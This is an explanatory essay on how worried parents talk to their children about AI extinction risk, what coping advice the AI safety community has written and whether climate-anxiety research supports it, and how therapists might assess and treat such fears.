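Children may therefore hear about a danger even when their parents say nothing at home. Wise's children picked up their worries about pandas elsewhere. But hearing about a danger frequently may matter less than one would expect. In *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)*, a survey of Czech university students, those who followed news of the war more often were more afraid of nuclear war, but the link was weak. Fear could also have led them to read more news, and findings about adults may not apply to children. Turning off the television when a six-year-old is in the room still seems sensible, since it takes almost no effort.

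Parents can also make children anxious by overprotecting them. A parent terrified of traffic might never let a ten-year-old walk to school. The child concludes that the streets are dangerous and that she couldn't cope with them, and she never gets the chance to find out otherwise. Parents who fear extinction have much less to forbid, because keeping a child indoors doesn't protect her from a superintelligence. They seem at least as likely to become more indulgent as more protective.

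In the clearest case of harm I know of, Joseph Carson gave up thinking about his future because his parents, who believed in Judgment Day, no longer cared about it. He didn't share their belief. A mother who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely could harm her son in the same way without ever mentioning AI, if she stopped asking about his exams. She could also harm him by becoming depressed or working every weekend, but depression and overwork in parents harm children whether or not a belief in catastrophe is the cause.

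### How worried parents raise their children

Wise has changed fairly little. Her children go to the local public school, partly because the pandemic convinced her that they wouldn't be happier if she took them out. She tries to lean "more grasshopper, less ant", after the fable in which the ant stores food all summer while the grasshopper sings. This means more hugs, more things the children enjoy, and more travel, even when they miss school for it.

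These are good choices whether or not a catastrophe comes. If none comes, a child who missed a week of school to see the sea has lost almost nothing, but one whose parents took her out of school for good has lost a great deal. If the world does end in ten years, the child who stayed in school will have spent that time with her friends. Wise says she doesn't want to be "a crackpot who fails to prepare" her children for a fairly normal future.

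Several parents who replied to Wise had reached similar conclusions. One had decided to change little, because children already benefit from being happy at school and feeling that they are getting good at something. But this parent thought it was now a bad idea to ask children what they wanted to be when they grew up. A friend of Wise's likewise thought that children shouldn't build their self-image around a future career. This advice follows more from short timelines than from a high p(doom), because careers could disappear even if AI turns out well.

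A parent of four sons aged 12 to 20 was more relaxed. This parent had spent a lot of time at a computer from about 1988, and their own parents can't have known what good would come of it. Their current job didn't exist when they were their sons' age. Another reader recommended teaching children to repair things and grow food, and storing about $100 worth of rice, beans and vitamins. Those preparations would help after a storm or an economic collapse, but not against extinction.

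The parents disagreed most about letting children use AI, which parents who have never heard of p(doom) argue about too. Some encouraged it so that their children would be prepared. Wise was reluctant because she thought the danger of a child "falling in love with the AI or something" outweighed the benefit, though she thought she might be unable to keep her children away from it in a few years. Another parent kept their children off chatbots and image generators so that the children would still feel proud of their own drawings.

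One father reported that his six-month-old son was so calm and alert that people called him "The Buddha". He wrote that he and his wife hadn't taught the baby this, but had become calm themselves, and the baby had picked it up from them. Children do model their parents' calm as well as their anxiety, but some babies are easy regardless, so a second child would be a better test of his explanation.

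### What should a parent say?

A reader of Wise's essay, whose first child was three months old, asked how parents who think extinction is likely and close can be honest about that belief and still protect their child's wellbeing. The reader offered no answer and hoped that somebody would work on the question.

Wise begins her account of what she tells her children with "Not a lot." Ross took a different view in 1984. He argued that adults push the fear of nuclear war out of their minds and that children are worse at doing so. He thought parents couldn't keep their children from feeling the fear and could choose only whether they had to deal with it alone.

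The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Ross was writing about children who already knew about the threat. Nuclear war was on television, and judging by Escalona's figures, most children over ten had thought about it. In 2024 most children had never heard that AI might kill everyone, so a parent who raised the subject would have created the fear as well as offered to help with it. Since September 2026 a teenager with a phone has probably come across the idea, so Ross's argument now applies to that teenager, but still not to most five-year-olds.

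Escalona (1962), *Children and the threat of nuclear war*, is a 27-page guide for parents that the Child Study Association of America sold for 40 cents. According to Time, she argued that nuclear war causes different psychological problems at different ages, so parents need different methods. All parents had the same difficulty, though, because they knew so little about the subject themselves. This difficulty is worse with AI, because experts disagree about whether there is a danger at all, whereas a parent in 1962 could at least explain what a bomb was.

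Recent advice on talking to children about AI is mostly about living with the technology. PBS News' *Why the tween years are a good time to talk* (2026) suggests that adults ask children how AI products are designed, why companies built them that way and how the products make them feel. Bernard and McNall (2026), in *Let's have open and intelligent conversations with our children about AI*, want parents and schools to put children at ease with AI, although they open with Stephen Hawking's warning that it "could spell the end of the human race". Karnal and Kreiter (2026), in *What We Tell Our Kids About AI*, worry that people are becoming so consumed by what might go wrong that they overlook what is going right.

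This advice is reasonable, and parents who think the danger is tiny can easily follow it. But a mother who puts the chance of extinction at 50% can't reassure her daughter about it without saying something she believes is false.

Parents who expect catastrophe don't have to tell their children everything they believe, however. Parents with a hereditary disease in the family don't usually explain the odds to a six-year-old, and few people would call them liars. They wait until the child asks or is old enough to use the information. Some believers also keep quiet around adults. One man who replied to Wise hoped to have children with his girlfriend but tried not to mention AI to her, because a podcast about it had made her very anxious. That seems harder to defend than silence towards a child, since his girlfriend is deciding whether to become a mother and might want to know what he thinks.

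For a parent who believes extinction is near, telling a child that it will never happen is dishonest and risky. A parent who discusses extinction on a public forum should expect their children to find the posts one day. A fourteen-year-old who discovers that her father lied about this may reasonably wonder what else he has lied about, at a time when she needs someone to talk to.

Many worried parents can truthfully reassure their children. Suppose a ten-year-old asks whether she will grow up. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% per decade and the danger is constant, she has about a 79% chance of avoiding it until she is 18, so her mother can honestly say "probably". At 50% per decade, her chance of avoiding it is about 57%, so "probably" is only just true, and the child will hear something much closer to "yes". Above about 58% per decade, "probably" is no longer true. For a four-year-old,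 who has fourteen years to go, it stops being true above about 39%.

Parents above those limits have no honest answer that will comfort a child who asks about the odds. Whatever their estimate, they can still truthfully say that nobody knows, that clever people disagree and that many adults are working to prevent a catastrophe. A parent who has changed their mind about the date before has good reason to stress that nobody knows.

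A frightening statement can upset a child even when the parent sincerely believes it. Abby Carson was being honest when she told her sixteen-year-old daughter that she would not get into heaven, and it upset the girl. A child also can't check a parent's forecast. If her father says there is a 50% chance that everybody will die, she will assume he knows this rather than treat it as his guess about a disputed subject.

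How much parents say should depend on the child's age, as Escalona argued. Most children under about six don't fully understand that death is permanent and happens to everyone. When a small child asks if robots will kill people, she may only want to know whether her parents will look after her, and they can tell her they will. Before answering, it also helps to find out what she has heard, because she may be frightened of something from a cartoon.

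Wise's daughter, watching for asteroids, had reached a more difficult stage. A child at that stage understands that everyone could die but has little sense of how likely anything is. Asteroids are an easy case because a parent can explain that big ones hardly ever hit us and that astronomers are watching for them. A parent who expects a catastrophe from AI can't say that it's unlikely, but can say something similar about people keeping watch, and then return to the family's normal routine.

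Teenagers have the strongest claim to know what their parents think, because they are making choices about their own futures. But the belief should change fewer of those choices than it seems. Many degrees are worth starting even if the chance of catastrophe is 50% per decade, so a sixteen-year-old who learns her mother's estimate will usually have no reason to drop chemistry. A better reason to tell her is that she is likely to hear about the risk anyway, perhaps from a stranger who is certain catastrophe is coming. Her mother can explain the arguments on both sides, admit that she may be wrong, and continue to take an interest in her daughter's schoolwork.

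Parents should be careful about making a child feel that she has to help. The Sheffield researchers found that some children feel responsible for a world that they think adults are mismanaging. A seventeen-year-old may enjoy going on a march with her mother, and it might make her feel less helpless. An eight-year-old who thinks it is up to her to stop the robots feels responsible for a problem that Anthropic's alignment team hasn't solved. A parent who works on AI safety can truthfully tell her that this is the parent's job and not hers.

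## What coping advice has the AI safety community written, and does research support it?

The AI safety community has written a great deal about how to stay calm, much of it in response to one post. On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced on LessWrong that the institute had a new strategy, "Death With Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that people working on the problem should therefore aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

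Given the date, some readers hoped Yudkowsky was joking. A commenter later explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that the only jokes were the title and a closing passage pretending that the rest was a joke.

He used "dignity" to mean anything that improves humanity's odds of survival, not going quietly. He measured it on a logarithmic scale, on which people who expect to lose can still make progress. If the probability of survival is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% therefore adds about as much dignity as raising it from 33% to 50%, although the second increase is about 170 times as large.

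Much of the practical advice was about honesty. Yudkowsky warned against assuming a plan will work on the grounds that everyone will die if it fails. He said people who do this rarely stop at one assumption. Someone who counts on three independent strokes of luck, each with a 20% chance, is planning for a world that has a 0.8% chance of existing. He also told readers not to lie to keep others calm and not to abandon their ethics in desperation. He advised against running through the streets wailing but said it was fine to break down in private or with a trusted friend. He wrote that he had burned himself out to some degree when the odds looked closer to even, and that he was now trying a little less hard.

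### Why it motivated some readers and distressed others

The post drew more than 500 comments. One reader wrote that it had finally convinced them to work on alignment, because they realised that nobody knew what to do. Another said it had brought them to tears, and guessed that such thoughts badly hurt between 10% and 40% of AI safety researchers. A third, who wanted a future with a volcano lair and catgirls, objected that aiming for dignity was emotionally the same as giving up, and didn't expect to fight nearly as hard for it.

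The explainer *MIRI's "Death With Dignity" but in 80 seconds* helps explain the disagreement. People who care only about whether humanity survives, and who think it almost certainly won't, have little reason to get out of bed. They could change their psychology, which is hard. They could come to believe that they can make survival likely, which is what people usually call hope. Or they could change their goal to improving the odds, as Yudkowsky proposed. This new goal helps people who have already lost hope, because they can achieve it even if everybody dies, but it is bad for people who were still working because they hoped to save humanity.

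One of Yudkowsky's colleagues liked both the post and the objection to it. He recommended trying several attitudes and keeping whichever one works.

Scammell and DivineMango (2022) collected the AI safety community's coping advice in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, which they expanded in April 2023. They warn that advice that is great for one person may be bad for another, and that these discussions can make an existing mental illness worse.

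Psychologists distinguish three kinds of coping, and the collection includes all of them. Problem-focused coping means trying to remove or reduce the threat. Emotion-focused coping means trying to change how one feels about it, by grieving, calming down, seeking comfort or thinking about something else. Meaning-focused coping means finding value, trust or grounds for hope in the situation without denying it. "Death With Dignity" is partly problem-focused, because Yudkowsky wanted people to keep working on alignment, and partly meaning-focused, because he gave them a reason to do so that doesn't depend on succeeding.

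### Acting on the problem

Jeffrey Ladish thought "dying with dignity" sounded depressing and would make him less effective. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he borrows the idea of an "out" from the card game Magic. An out is a card that could still save a losing player, and good players look for outs and play to benefit if one turns up. This comes close to the wishful planning Yudkowsky warned about, but a player can prepare for a lucky card while remembering that it probably won't come. Ladish says he differs from Yudkowsky more in tone than in strategy.

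Nobody seems to have tested whether taking action on AI makes people feel better, but researchers have tested this for climate change. For *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people’s collective environmental action*, Thompson, Curtin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 151 British environmental activists and volunteers and 90 other people, all aged 16 to 35, three times over a year. The table shows how the activists and volunteers differed from the comparison group at each follow-up, adjusted for starting scores. Each measure has its own scale, so the sizes of the differences can't be compared between rows.

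| Measure | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | +5.61 | +2.24 |
| General distress (anxiety and depression symptoms) | −3.74 | −1.14 (may be chance) |
| Distress about the climate | +5.38 | −4.21 (may be chance) |
| Disruption of daily life by thoughts and feelings about the climate | −0.71 (may be chance) | −5.52 |
| Feeling connected to other people | +6.42 | −0.19 (may be chance) |

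At six months the activists and volunteers felt better in general but worse about the climate. By twelve months the gain in wellbeing had shrunk, and thoughts about the climate were disrupting their lives less. Perhaps people who join a campaign learn alarming things at first and later get used to them. One participant said that a sense of community replaces dread and anger as people get more involved.

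However, these people already called themselves activists or volunteers at the start, so the study did not test what happens when somebody joins. If activism raised wellbeing by 5.61 points in six months, existing activists should have started well ahead of everybody else, but they were only 1.88 points ahead. Dropouts may be part of the explanation, since only 127 of the 241 participants completed the final survey. The researchers gave extra weight to people who resembled the dropouts in characteristics such as age and income, but that can't correct for activists who dropped out because they had burnt out.

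Studies that measured people only once are less encouraging. *Climate Change Worry in Italian Young Adults* (2026) reports that more committed activists were more confident that they could make a difference, but also worried more and had poorer mental health. A Canadian study, *The relationships among nature connectedness, climate anxiety, climate action, climate knowledge* (2023), found that individual action was associated with less psychological distress and collective action with more. An earlier study, conducted after severe bushfires, had found the same. This difference matters for AI because there are hardly any individual actions comparable to cycling to work to reduce emissions. Almost everything a worried person can do about AI involves campaigning, donating or changing careers.

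The distress may come before the action, because frightened people have more reason to join a protest. The Swedish psychologist Maria Ojala has also linked problem-focused coping with greater climate anxiety. *Examining the relationship between ecological anxiety and pro-environmental behavior*, which cites her work, leaves open whether anxiety leads to action or results from it. It also cites Clarke's argument that action usually helps people cope, but lowers their wellbeing when the problem is too big for them to solve alone. AI alignment is too big for almost anyone to solve alone.

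Schwartz and colleagues were more hopeful about activism in 2022, calling it a "buffer" in the title of their study of 284 Americans aged 18 to 35. According to *Exploring eco-anxiety among women amid climate-induced heat*, they measured two parts of climate anxiety: upsetting thoughts and feelings, and trouble functioning day to day. Both were associated with symptoms of generalised anxiety, but only trouble functioning was associated with more depression. If activism is a buffer, these links should be weaker among activists. Even that wouldn't prove that activism protects people, because badly depressed people are unlikely to take part in it.

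### When action exhausts people

The activists and volunteers in the British study also described burnout, frustration and the feeling that they weren't doing enough. One said it was easy to get "bogged down by the existential crisis", and coped by working hard and then switching off completely. Trouble switching off was the most common problem in Spencer Greenberg's survey of AI safety workers.

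A LessWrong reader in their forties, who had campaigned on superhuman AI since their twenties, had watched many activists from those years burn out. They thought they had mostly escaped because they had always been "consciously half-assing it", helping when it was easy and fun and shirking when it wasn't. Someone who gives five hours a week for twenty years contributes more hours than someone who gives sixty hours a week for eighteen months and then quits. But if the catastrophe is three years away, the person who gives sixty hours a week contributes more, even after quitting early.

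Anna Salamon makes a similar argument in a post that Scammell and DivineMango summarise. She says working to exhaustion makes sense in an emergency that will soon be over, because people can recover afterwards. She thinks AI is an emergency in an important sense, but she doesn't think most people would help more by burning out now.

Another forum user suggested that people who live far from other AI safety workers contact their members of Congress every month or two, delete Twitter and otherwise not think about AI much. This would probably have suited the content writer who spent her free time looking up other people's p(doom), because she would have read far less about the danger while doing slightly more about it.

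### Accepting what cannot be changed

Gretta Duleba was a therapist for years before she went to work at MIRI, which she calls "one of the doomiest places around". Her speech *For every ailment under the sun*, for the non-religious winter gathering Secular Solstice, starts from a nursery rhyme: if there is a remedy, try to find it, and if there is none, never mind it. She advises people to sort their worries into what they can control and what they can't. She puts existential risk mainly in the second group for most people.

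She uses "acceptance" to mean seeing how limited one's own power is and grieving over it for a while, then setting the grief aside and returning to it later. It doesn't mean cheering up. She has three children, and when she thinks about their lives being cut short, the pain is so sharp that she can barely breathe. But she has noticed that the feeling peaks and then recedes, because her body can't keep it up for long, and that her children are still there afterward.

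Duleba advises people to put their effort into something they can affect, even if it has nothing to do with AI. She says people thrive on trying and will be glad of what they have built whether or not the catastrophe comes. She also suggests making plenty of time for play instead of working for a reward decades away. This is all close to Zvi Mowshowitz's advice to live a normal life, though she is less confident that the old rules for planning a life still hold.

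The climate studies provide little evidence about acceptance of this kind. The young people in the British study who weren't activists often felt powerless, and some had stopped thinking about climate change, which Thompson and colleagues interpret as a defence against a threat people can't control. Duleba's listeners would also spend most of the week not thinking about AI, but they would have faced the threat first. A questionnaire might not detect this difference, and nobody seems to have tested whether it matters.

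Her advice is most useful to people who clearly can't affect the outcome. It is riskier for an engineer at an AI company, who may decide the danger is beyond their control because that is more comfortable than resigning.

### Leaving the "game"

Another LessWrong writer, Valentine, had feared AI for several years, ending in a brush with severe depression and suicide. In "Here's the exit", which Scammell and DivineMango call controversial, he argues that much of LessWrong's discussion of AI risk works like an addiction.

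Valentine argues that people whose hearts pound when they read about AI are "hallucinating", because a pounding heart prepares the body to fight or run within the next few minutes, and nothing anyone does in that time will stop a superintelligence. He says repeatedly that AI may really be dangerous, but he thinks these people are reacting to some older pain, which they avoid by thinking hard about AI. The thinking brings brief relief, so they do more of it. He advises them to notice when the thoughts come, spend a few seconds feeling their feet and breath, then carry on, and to do this again and again.

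Several readers recognised themselves in Valentine's description. One wrote that the advice would have been tremendously good for them at an earlier stage, and that they still thought AI might kill everyone. The description also fits the content writer, who kept looking for one more expert opinion but never felt reassured for long.

Valentine applies this explanation to everyone who is afraid, but a woman waiting for a biopsy result may also have a pounding heart, and she isn't hiding from some other pain. One reader imagined being locked in a room without water, behind a door with a five-digit combination lock. Trying every code at one per second would take about 28 hours, so the prisoner would have to act to survive, but a few minutes' delay wouldn't be fatal. Another reader rightly replied that panic wouldn't help the prisoner either. This supports Valentine's advice to calm down, but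 not his claim that the frightened person has misunderstood the situation.

Other readers objected that people can do useful work while still afraid, and that working through trauma can become as absorbing as worrying about AI. One reader already used similar bodily techniques, but felt helpless and frozen when they read the post. They took it to mean they couldn't trust themselves. Valentine also wrote that the need to ask "what about the real AI problem?" came from the addiction, which makes it hard to disagree with him without seeming to prove his point.

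One critic said the post would have been very valuable if it had claimed only that some people's terror about AI has other causes, and suggested how people could check whether theirs does. That narrower claim is plausible, and it would help people whose fear rises and falls with other things in their lives. It wouldn't harm those who are simply afraid of dying.

### Deciding not to fall apart

Journalists sometimes ask Yudkowsky how he copes with the end of the world. His December 2025 post *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* gives three answers, which he predicts will help almost nobody. First, as a fiction writer, he finds the character who goes mad as doom approaches a cliché, and he refuses to act like one. Second, he tries not to turn the end of the world into a story about his own feelings. Third, he simply decides to stay sane.

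He compares this decision to a trick for getting out of bed. He pictures himself getting up in a few seconds and lets the picture turn into the movement. Similarly, he avoids picturing himself breaking down in the future, since he thinks some people fall apart partly because they expected to.

Raymond Arnold, who had asked Yudkowsky to write the post, said that this sort of advice had helped him notice that he was being melodramatic and could choose not to be. Someone with panic attacks has a different problem, as Yudkowsky accepts. He writes that if the cause is in a person's brain chemistry, medication is probably faster and more effective than clearer thinking. But he also sums up his position as "Sanity is a skill issue", by which he means that people can learn it. Somebody who is already ashamed of not coping may hear that as an accusation.

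His methods also didn't prevent exhaustion. He says he began choosing not to be a dramatic character at about age nine, but by 2022 he had partly burned himself out.

One reader made a more practical objection, that people whose sense of purpose depended on leaving a mark on the world need to know what to do now, as well as what to avoid. Someone answered that the basic plan was to stay still and die quietly, and that anyone who thought of a better plan could switch to it. This is reasonable as a minimum standard, but it won't help many people get through an ordinary day.

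### Finding meaning without expecting to win

Duncan Sabien offers a better plan in one of the posts that Scammell and DivineMango collected. He suggests defining victory as having done one's best with what one had. By that definition, the end of humanity would still be a tragedy, but it wouldn't make the person a failure. This could help with the guilt that many of Greenberg's respondents reported, as long as doing one's best includes getting enough sleep.

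At the Bay Area's Secular Solstice in December 2022, Clara Collier read from an essay that C. S. Lewis wrote about the atomic bomb. Lewis pointed out that his readers were already sentenced to death before scientists invented the bomb. If it came, he wanted people to be doing "sensible and human things" such as teaching, bathing the children and playing tennis. His advice works for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely because these activities are worth doing even if they don't last.

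Researchers have mostly tested hope, a narrower kind of meaning, and it doesn't reliably reduce worry. In *Scoping review*, a 2026 overview of research on young people's climate worry, three studies linked hope or a sense of agency to more worry, while two found more worry among people who were pessimistic or doubted their own abilities. *Hope and Fear*, a 2026 survey of older teenagers in California, found no link between positive feelings about the climate and climate anxiety. Activism rose with both positive and negative feelings.

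In the British study, the activists and volunteers had become much more hopeful by six months and were less troubled by the climate at twelve months. Thompson and colleagues tested whether the first change explained the second. Surprisingly, people whose hope had grown more tended to be more troubled later, perhaps because people who start to hope also start to care more about losing. The improvement must have happened for some other reason. People who came to feel more connected to others also tended to be more troubled later, though feeling more connected did account for about 13% of the gain in general wellbeing.

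Hope may be good for people without making them less afraid. A member of the climate protest group Scientist Rebellion told LessWrong readers that depression had left some activists unable to act, and that the group now treats mental health as a problem to solve. Members ask themselves which kinds of activism energise them and which harm them, then try to do more of the energising kinds. In the group's experience, people don't need optimism to find the kind of hope that keeps them going. The member said this approach was working but gave no figures.

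### Two young people

In *Turning 20 in the probable pre-apocalypse*, Mahajan (2025), a student who works on AI safety, describes trying several of these approaches at once. Mahajan felt that everything was extremely urgent, but also hopeless because one person could have almost no effect on the risk. For months, Mahajan could cry at the sight of a leaf or a building, thinking of it ending. By December 2025, Mahajan cried less, hugged people more tightly, and had stopped going to lectures to make time for research. Mahajan worked some days until too tired to form a sentence, and spent others on "self-destructive rotting". Friends said Mahajan looked happier than in months.

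Some readers worried about burnout. Mahajan replied that the post sounded more depressed than intended, that most days were pretty happy, and that Mahajan had a plan for what to give up if burnout came. Planning ahead is sensible because exhausted people are bad at deciding what to drop.

A 24-year-old who replied had read "Death With Dignity" at 21. They had gone through what they called "existential hell" and were now much calmer, though they still took the risk seriously and worked on AI safety. They wrote that fear is a transitional state. This is encouraging for people who expect to feel terrible for as long as their p(doom) stays high.

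That account may not be typical. Another reader, who was 21, had spent much of the previous semester in a depressive cycle and had tried to escape it through romance, which led to their most depressing Christmas yet. They knew nobody nearby who took the danger seriously. People who are still miserable, or who recovered by leaving the forum, are also less likely to come back and give advice than others who recovered.

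### Do peer groups help?

A forum post can't do much for someone who has nobody to talk to. The organisation Rethink Wellbeing supports the mental health of people who try to do good. It runs groups in which members guide one another through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. A grant from an effective altruism fund lets it offer the groups for free. In 2026 it planned to prioritise AI safety workers in its next round, starting in November.

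Its operations lead wrote on the EA Forum that results from earlier groups suggested the programme could add four to eight productive hours a week. The provider has an interest in reporting a benefit, and those groups were drawn from effective altruism in general. She didn't say how the organisation measured productive hours, or compare members with similar people who hadn't joined. People tend to sign up for help when they feel at their worst, so many would have improved anyway.

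The figure of four to eight hours gained a week is also suspiciously large. Claude Fable 5's estimate of the field's losses implies that each affected person loses about an eighth of their work, or five hours of a 40-hour week, so the programme would be recovering most of that loss or more than all of it. The people who join may have lost more than average. Even one extra hour a week would be worth having from a free programme, if the gain is real.

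Getting people to join may be harder than running the groups. The operations lead said many people who could benefit from the groups never hear about them. Some people who need help may also not want it, or may think they can't spare the time. A community directory lists 80 coaches and therapists, but one coach who had worked for almost five years reported only about a dozen enquiries from effective altruists outside conferences.

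People can get support from gatherings that have another purpose. An engineer from another safety-critical industry described regular meetings of people who did the same job at different companies. They met to solve technical problems, but the engineer later realised that the meetings had also made the work feel less lonely. AI safety workers who would never join a support group might go to meetings like these, or to a weekly football match.

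### Does calm dull a warranted alarm?

If AI may kill everyone, fear is an appropriate response, and soothing people could make them less likely to act. Mahajan worried that feeling deeply okay might turn into an unfounded belief that everything would be okay. One LessWrong reader felt so little fear that they pictured the catastrophe to find out whether they truly believed in it, and felt a calm sadness.

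Some evidence supports the objection. In *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action*, a 2026 British study, people who were more concerned about the climate were more likely to take action, partly because they were also more anxious. If the same is true of AI, a programme that removed people's anxiety might reduce the number of campaigners. But anxiety explained only part of the link, so people who are concerned but not anxious should still be more likely to act than people who don't care.

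People who act out of fear may also choose badly. A terrified graduate who takes the first AI job on offer, for example, may end up making AI more powerful. One 21-year-old who had recovered from depression told Mahajan that constant fear had harmed their reasoning, and that they were now calmer, more ambitious and more effective. They admitted that calm can also lead people to do less than they should. A reader of Valentine's post proposed a proper test, in which a frightened group and a calm group work on the same research problem, but nobody seems to have run it.

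The objection is strongest for people helping to build AI. An AI company employee who feels sick about the work may have a good reason, and a coach who removes the feeling without discussing the work could make it easier for the employee to keep doing harm. Most other people have already noticed the danger and done what they can, so staying frightened achieves little.

People can check whether calm has affected their judgement by writing down their p(doom) before they start a meditation course or join a group. If it later halves and they have learned nothing new about AI, they have reason to be suspicious. The new estimate may reflect wishful thinking, or the old one may have been partly a symptom of depression, and they would need to review the arguments to find out which.

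## When does the fear need treatment, and what treatment suits a fear that may be realistic?

People who still struggle after trying self-help or a peer group may turn to a therapist, and by autumn 2026 some therapists were hearing a lot about AI. Candice Thompson, a psychotherapist in Silicon Valley, told The New York Times for a 1 October article that she now regularly discussed clients' fears about AI. According to *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026), she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career, and it was affecting even clients who didn't work in tech.

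That sounds like fear of extinction, but Thompson may have meant something broader. In November she described tech workers who were worried about losing their jobs, or unhappy that their employer had abruptly become an AI company (Mousicos, *Psychotherapist Says Workers May Be Struggling With AI*, 2026). Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, told Deseret News about "techistential dread", the dizzying feeling of not knowing whether a new technology will create opportunities or threaten human thriving. That term could also cover both career worries and fear of extinction.

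Advice for the fear of becoming obsolete can be useless for the fear of superintelligence. MindSite News' *What Was I Made For?* (2026) describes people with the first fear, who keep their jobs but feel less and less necessary. According to Futurism's *AI Anxiety*, the psychologist Elaine Ryan tells anxious clients to get to know AI instead of avoiding it. That could help an accountant who finds chatbots intimidating, but an engineer who fears superintelligence probably uses AI all day already and may get more frightened each time it improves.

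*AI and Existential Dread* (Edgington and Nelson, 2026), a short paper on teenagers, suggests explaining to them that AI has limitations and isn't conscious. This might comfort a boy who feels that a machine writes better essays than he does, at least until AI improves. It wouldn't reassure a girl who thinks AI will kill her, because an AI wouldn't need to be conscious to do that. The paper's advice to ask open-ended questions is more useful, since standard intake forms may miss this kind of fear. A client can also fear both being outdone by AI and being killed by it, like the content writer who kept looking up other people's p(doom).

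Nobody seems to have counted how many therapy clients are afraid of extinction. Coleman expects the number of clients with AI anxiety to rise exponentially, but the therapists whom reporters interview are not typical, and Thompson works where many people in the AI industry live. KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026) reports in its headline that one in four Americans is anxious about AI. The article appeared on a Seattle television station's news site, but it was written for Thriveworks, a company that sells therapy, so it is best read as marketing. It also covers everything from irritating customer service chatbots to existential dread, so even a perfect survey of that kind would reveal little about doom beliefs.

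### When is worry a disorder?

Early in 2026 a patient told Grant Blashki, an Australian doctor, "I think I've got anxiety about AI." In *'I think I have AI anxiety'* (Blashki, 2026), he writes that the patient had a persistent unease but no sign of clinical anxiety, and he calls the unease "not irrational". Most of the article concerns jobs, privacy and misinformation. He thought that most people didn't fear an AI apocalypse day to day, but that the fear came up when AI was in the news, as it constantly was seven months later.

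A clinician can usually tell whether someone who fears an AI catastrophe is ill without deciding whether AI is dangerous. Suppose two women both put the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 30%. One gets upset about it most days and writes to her senator, but still manages her daily life. The other lies awake until three every morning and has had a warning at work for reading AI news at her desk. Only the second clearly needs treatment, and a therapist would learn this by asking about sleep and work, not by discussing the 30%.

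The best-known diagnosis is generalised anxiety disorder. The standard American criteria require excessive worry about several subjects, on most days for at least six months, that the person finds hard to control. The worry must also come with symptoms such as muscle tension, irritability or poor sleep, and cause serious distress or interfere with ordinary life. A man who worries about AI, work and his health therefore fits the criteria much better than a man who worries only about AI, even if the second man is in a worse state. Someone who wasn't a worrier before the warnings of 8 September 2026 couldn't meet the six-month requirement until March 2027, but could still need help sooner. In the meantime, a clinician might diagnose an adjustment disorder, which covers people who react badly to a particular event or change.

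Worry can be "excessive" at any p(doom) if it has stopped achieving anything, even though the word seems to call for a judgment about how likely the catastrophe is. Half an hour of worry might help a person decide whether to change jobs or go on a march. Another four hours on the same thoughts at night won't make the catastrophe less likely, and will make the next day worse.

In obsessive-compulsive disorder, unwanted thoughts or images keep intruding, and the person feels driven to do something repeatedly to relieve the distress. Reading forecasts can become one of these repeated acts. A clinician would ask the content writer what happened on a day when she didn't look anything up. If dread built up until she checked, and the relief lasted ten minutes, the checking would look like a compulsion. In the usual treatment, patients face the thought that frightens them and resist the urge to check.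 The therapist doesn't have to settle whether the fear is realistic, because patients practise leaving that question unanswered.

Depression is harder to separate from a doom belief because hopelessness is both a symptom of depression and a plausible reaction to expecting catastrophe. It helps to ask when the client's low mood started and whether they also feel hopeless about things unrelated to AI, such as whether anybody likes them. A therapist could also ask how they would feel if researchers solved alignment tomorrow. If they say they would feel much the same, AI may be the focus of their depression rather than its cause. This isn't a reliable test, though, because depressed people often can't imagine feeling better about anything.

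One forum user who was struggling badly noticed that their mood improved during periods when they deliberately didn't think about AI risk, although their belief in it hadn't changed. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that a therapist might be able to help such a client without changing their estimate of the risk.

### Could a doom belief be a delusion?

A delusion is a fixed belief that doesn't respond to contrary evidence, and clinicians don't normally apply the word to beliefs that many people in the patient's community share. Believing that AI may well kill everyone is therefore not a delusion in itself. Geoffrey Hinton and people who run AI companies take the possibility seriously, and a patient may have got the idea from them. Even Harold Camping's followers, who were certain of the date the world would end, wouldn't usually count as deluded, because they had learned the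 date from a preacher and believed it together.

A man who thinks a superintelligence already exists and is sending him messages through number plates is in a different position, as is a woman who believes she alone has been chosen to stop it. Their conclusions don't follow from the arguments for AI risk, and other people who accept those arguments would be alarmed to hear them. A clinician would ask how the person came to the belief, why they think others disagree, and whether anything could change their mind.

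Psychiatrists have long used jealousy to make a similar point. A husband who is certain, from the way the neighbour parks his car, that his wife is having an affair may be deluded even if he is right. Likewise, a patient could have a delusion about AI even if AI really is about to kill everyone. The clinician can treat the psychosis without taking a side on whether AI is that dangerous, and would be wrong to assume that a patient is well because some of his claims are also reported in the news.

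A very high p(doom) isn't enough to make this diagnosis. Someone at 40% who gets angry when asked why is more rigid than someone at 95% who follows the counterarguments and would lower the number if those arguments got stronger.

### Why telling clients that the fear is irrational can fail

Therapists often help anxious people by examining the evidence for a frightening thought. If a client is sure his plane will crash, he and the therapist can look up how rarely planes crash. The Thriveworks article recommends a version of this for AI anxiety, in which people challenge their negative thoughts.

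A therapist has no accident statistics to reassure a client who fears AI. The client may also know far more about the subject than the therapist does. Igor Ivanov's client Bella probably did, and she felt more alone when her therapist treated her fear as irrational. A therapist who says the experts aren't worried will lose the trust of a client who can quote Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic. If the reassurance does work, the therapist may become one more person the client turns to for it after every alarming headline.

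Part of the difficulty is that therapists often don't know what AI work involves. In a LessWrong post, *Nominate a therapist to be trained to work with AI researchers*, the clinician Ramaiz (2026) says that people who work in AI tend to spend their first few sessions explaining their jobs. Ramaiz knew of no training for therapists who treat them, and in December 2026 announced a free course of two online classes, to start in January, followed by a public directory of the therapists who complete it. The classes could spare clients a lot of explaining, but they can't make a therapist a good judge of AI forecasts, and a listing in the directory will show only that the therapist took the course.

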